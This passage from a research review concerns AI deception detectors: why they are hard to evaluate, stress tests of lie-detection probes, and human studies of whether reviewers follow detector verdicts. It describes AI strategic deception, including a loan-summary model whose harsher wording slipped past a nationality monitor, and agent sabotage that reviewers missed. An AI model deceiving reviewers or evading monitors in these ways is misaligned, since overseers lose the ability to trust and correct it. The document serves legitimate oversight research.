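Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker one, which they consider plausible, is that a detector can be one of several tools for finding misbehavior. The stronger one is that a detector could justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. They think current methods are far from achieving this.

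### Why it is hard to test a lie detector

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples that they know to be lies. With people, they can ask someone to lie about what they did yesterday. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, argues that nobody yet has the right examples for AI. The paper is mainly about strategic deception, in which an AI tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

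A misleading answer can be closer to a reflex than to a planned lie. Smith and colleagues contrast a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will think with an opossum that plays dead by instinct. They discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically in its summaries, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model planned to hide its reasons or just picked up a habit of harsher wording.

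Researchers can sometimes tell these apart by changing the situation. The owner of a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden could act openly skeptical and see whether the dog changes tactics. Similarly, researchers can change the information an AI has about its listener and see whether its story changes.

Another problem is that researchers often get a model to lie by giving it a role, and the model may then be acting a part as instructed, without aiming to mislead anybody. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts its earlier statements may be sincere. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing models trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted. If they didn't, a detector that flagged no lie was right, but the test would have counted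 a miss.

Looking for statements that the model believes to be false is easier than also judging whether it means to deceive, but researchers must still find out what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues relied on written reasoning, which they acknowledge is partly circular. Establishing a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so their tests could include only models whose lies someone could already detect in some way.

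von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied role-play directly. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to separate the false answers from the true ones, especially when both followed the same instruction to play a character.

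To find out what the probes had been detecting, the researchers separated truth from things that usually go with it. In one test, they asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer broke the instruction by using round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, used square ones. A probe that detects disobedience would flag the right answer as the lie. Another test used examples of wrong answers to make a false answer more likely than a true one, and a third gave a character a false belief that it might or might not express. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe by von Klinski and colleagues passed them all, but they had designed its training data to avoid this kind of confusion, so it needs testing on problems they did not anticipate.

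Researchers also disagree about whether a probe should flag role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues want it to flag false statements made in character, because these can harm users whatever the reason for them. Natarajan and colleagues think AI companies would prefer to separate worrying deception from harmless role-play. A single accuracy score can't show which kind of detector is better, because that depends on the reviewer's task. Someone checking an AI's factual claims would want false statements in role-play flagged, but someone looking for a model with hidden aims would find many of those alarms a nuisance.

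### Whether people follow a detector's verdict

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested what people do with a lie detector's verdict. They collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained a classifier on the text. Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement. They knew that half of the statements were lies, they earned £0.50 for a correct judgment, and they knew that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

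People who judged alone called only 19% of the statements lies. Another group automatically saw the algorithm's verdict, and 87% of them agreed when the verdict was "true", but only 40% agreed when it was "lie". The hit and false-alarm rates below follow from the published accusation rates and accuracy.

| | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 16% | 23% | −0.26 | 0.88 |
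| People shown the verdict | 37% | 24% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Algorithm alone | 81% | 47% | 0.94 | −0.40 |

The algorithm's verdict more than doubled the share of lies that people caught and barely changed how often they accused honest writers. This was better than a general warning, which tends to raise both. But people still caught fewer than half as many lies as the algorithm did, and their accuracy was 56%, compared with 67% for the algorithm.

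A third group could buy the verdict for £0.05, and 31% of them did. These buyers nearly always followed it, even when the verdict was "lie" (85%). They may have been people who already trusted algorithms, rather than people who became more willing to take advice because they had asked for it. Suppose 31% of the people who saw the verdict automatically were like the buyers, and the rest ignored it and accused about 20% of writers. Then about 40% of the whole group would make an accusation when the verdict was "lie" and 15% when it was "true", close to the actual figures of 40% and 13%.

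If this is right, the average of 40% combines a minority who nearly always followed the detector's verdict with a majority who ignored it. Making the tool optional would not have solved this, because the group that could buy the verdict was no more accurate than chance overall. An organization would need to know which of its reviewers always follow the detector, since they add little to it.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* describes a similar experiment with 373 people. Each judged ten accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, and saw a verdict presented as coming from an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up the verdicts, which were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told participants how accurate the detector was. Both the verdicts and the participants' answers were given on a sliding scale from certainly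 a lie to certainly true.

In the group with the more accurate detector, people's ratings had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector's own ratings. Their sensitivity, measured by d′, was just over half the detector's, and they would have done better by copying its ratings. In the other group, people's AUC was 0.57 and the detector's was 0.54, not a significant difference. People evidently took the detector's accuracy into account, but not enough.

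People resisted the detector's accusations more than its verdicts of honesty. After an accusation, their ratings were on average 19 points out of 100 closer to the honest end of the scale than the detector's, while after a verdict of honesty they were only 5 points closer to the deceptive end. The gap was widest for the most confident accusations, and the researchers interpret this as an aversion to such accusations.

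Part of that last result may come from the scale. Someone who ignored the detector and rated everything near the middle would be furthest from its most extreme verdicts. This can't explain why people departed further from accusations than from verdicts of honesty, because the middle is equally far from both ends. In a further analysis, the gap between people's ratings and the detector's verdicts grew with the detector's confidence only for accusations, so the reluctance to accuse seems real.

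The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that people overrate their own ability to spot lies, and those who thought they were better than the AI departed further from its verdicts (correlation 0.34). The second is the truth-default, together with the social penalty for calling someone a liar. They also cite earlier work in which a classifier was 69% accurate, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

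Participants were wrong to resist a detector that was right 89% of the time when half the statements were lies. Real detectors are usually less accurate. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 years of research on programs that look for lies in people's statements and found an average accuracy of 74.4% with equal numbers of lies and truths. Large language models had not raised that average. Only 24% of the programs had been tested on independent data, where they tended to do worse. When 90% of the statements in a dataset belonged to one class, accuracy was typically about 84%, so always guessing that class would have been right more often.

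Reviewers also have more reason to resist a detector's accusations when lies are rare. Suppose a detector classifies 74% of both lies and truths correctly, and 20 of 1,000 statements are lies. It would make about 270 accusations, and only about 15 would be right. A reviewer who treated each accusation as proof would nearly always be wrong, so it would be more sensible to treat one as a reason to check the statement.

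### Accusing an AI instead of a person

In both experiments, people had to accuse another person. Neither tested whether reviewers would be equally reluctant to accuse an AI.

Reviewers of AI outputs may be less reluctant. Von Schenk and colleagues' participants knew that a false accusation could cost an honest stranger money. An AI has no money to lose, and most people probably don't worry about insulting it. A reviewer can also reject an AI's report by saying only that a claim needs checking, without calling the AI a liar.

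But kindness to the speaker may not be the main reason for the reluctance. Participants who saw the made-up detector resisted its accusations even though they had no information about what would happen to the people they accused. People in Xu and colleagues' study seem to have missed most of the sabotage in SHADE-Arena, although they were judging AI agents. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people rejected false answers from GPT-5 less often than false answers from another person. This comparison is only suggestive, because disagreeing with an answer is milder than accusing someone of lying and the AI argued its case better, but it gives no sign that people are more willing to challenge an AI.

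Reviewers also have their own reasons to avoid challenging an agent's work. If they reject it, someone may have to redo it, and a false alarm can make them look obstructive to colleagues who are waiting for the work. I suspect these consequences would keep reviewers somewhat reluctant even if nobody minded offending the AI.

Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same transcripts and detector verdicts, but telling half the participants that a person wrote the messages and the other half that an AI did. They could also vary whether a rejection costs the author money or creates extra work for the reviewer. If participants followed accusations against an AI more often than accusations against a person, but only when rejection would cost the human author money, the reluctance would be mainly social.

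Varying the form of the warning would also be worthwhile. A probe's score can indicate that an answer looks deceptive, but not which claim is false. If Levine is right, a reviewer who gets only a score and finds no evidence may well go back to believing the report. A warning that a file listed as read is missing from the agent's log would give the reviewer something to confirm, without anyone having to decide whether the AI had lied.
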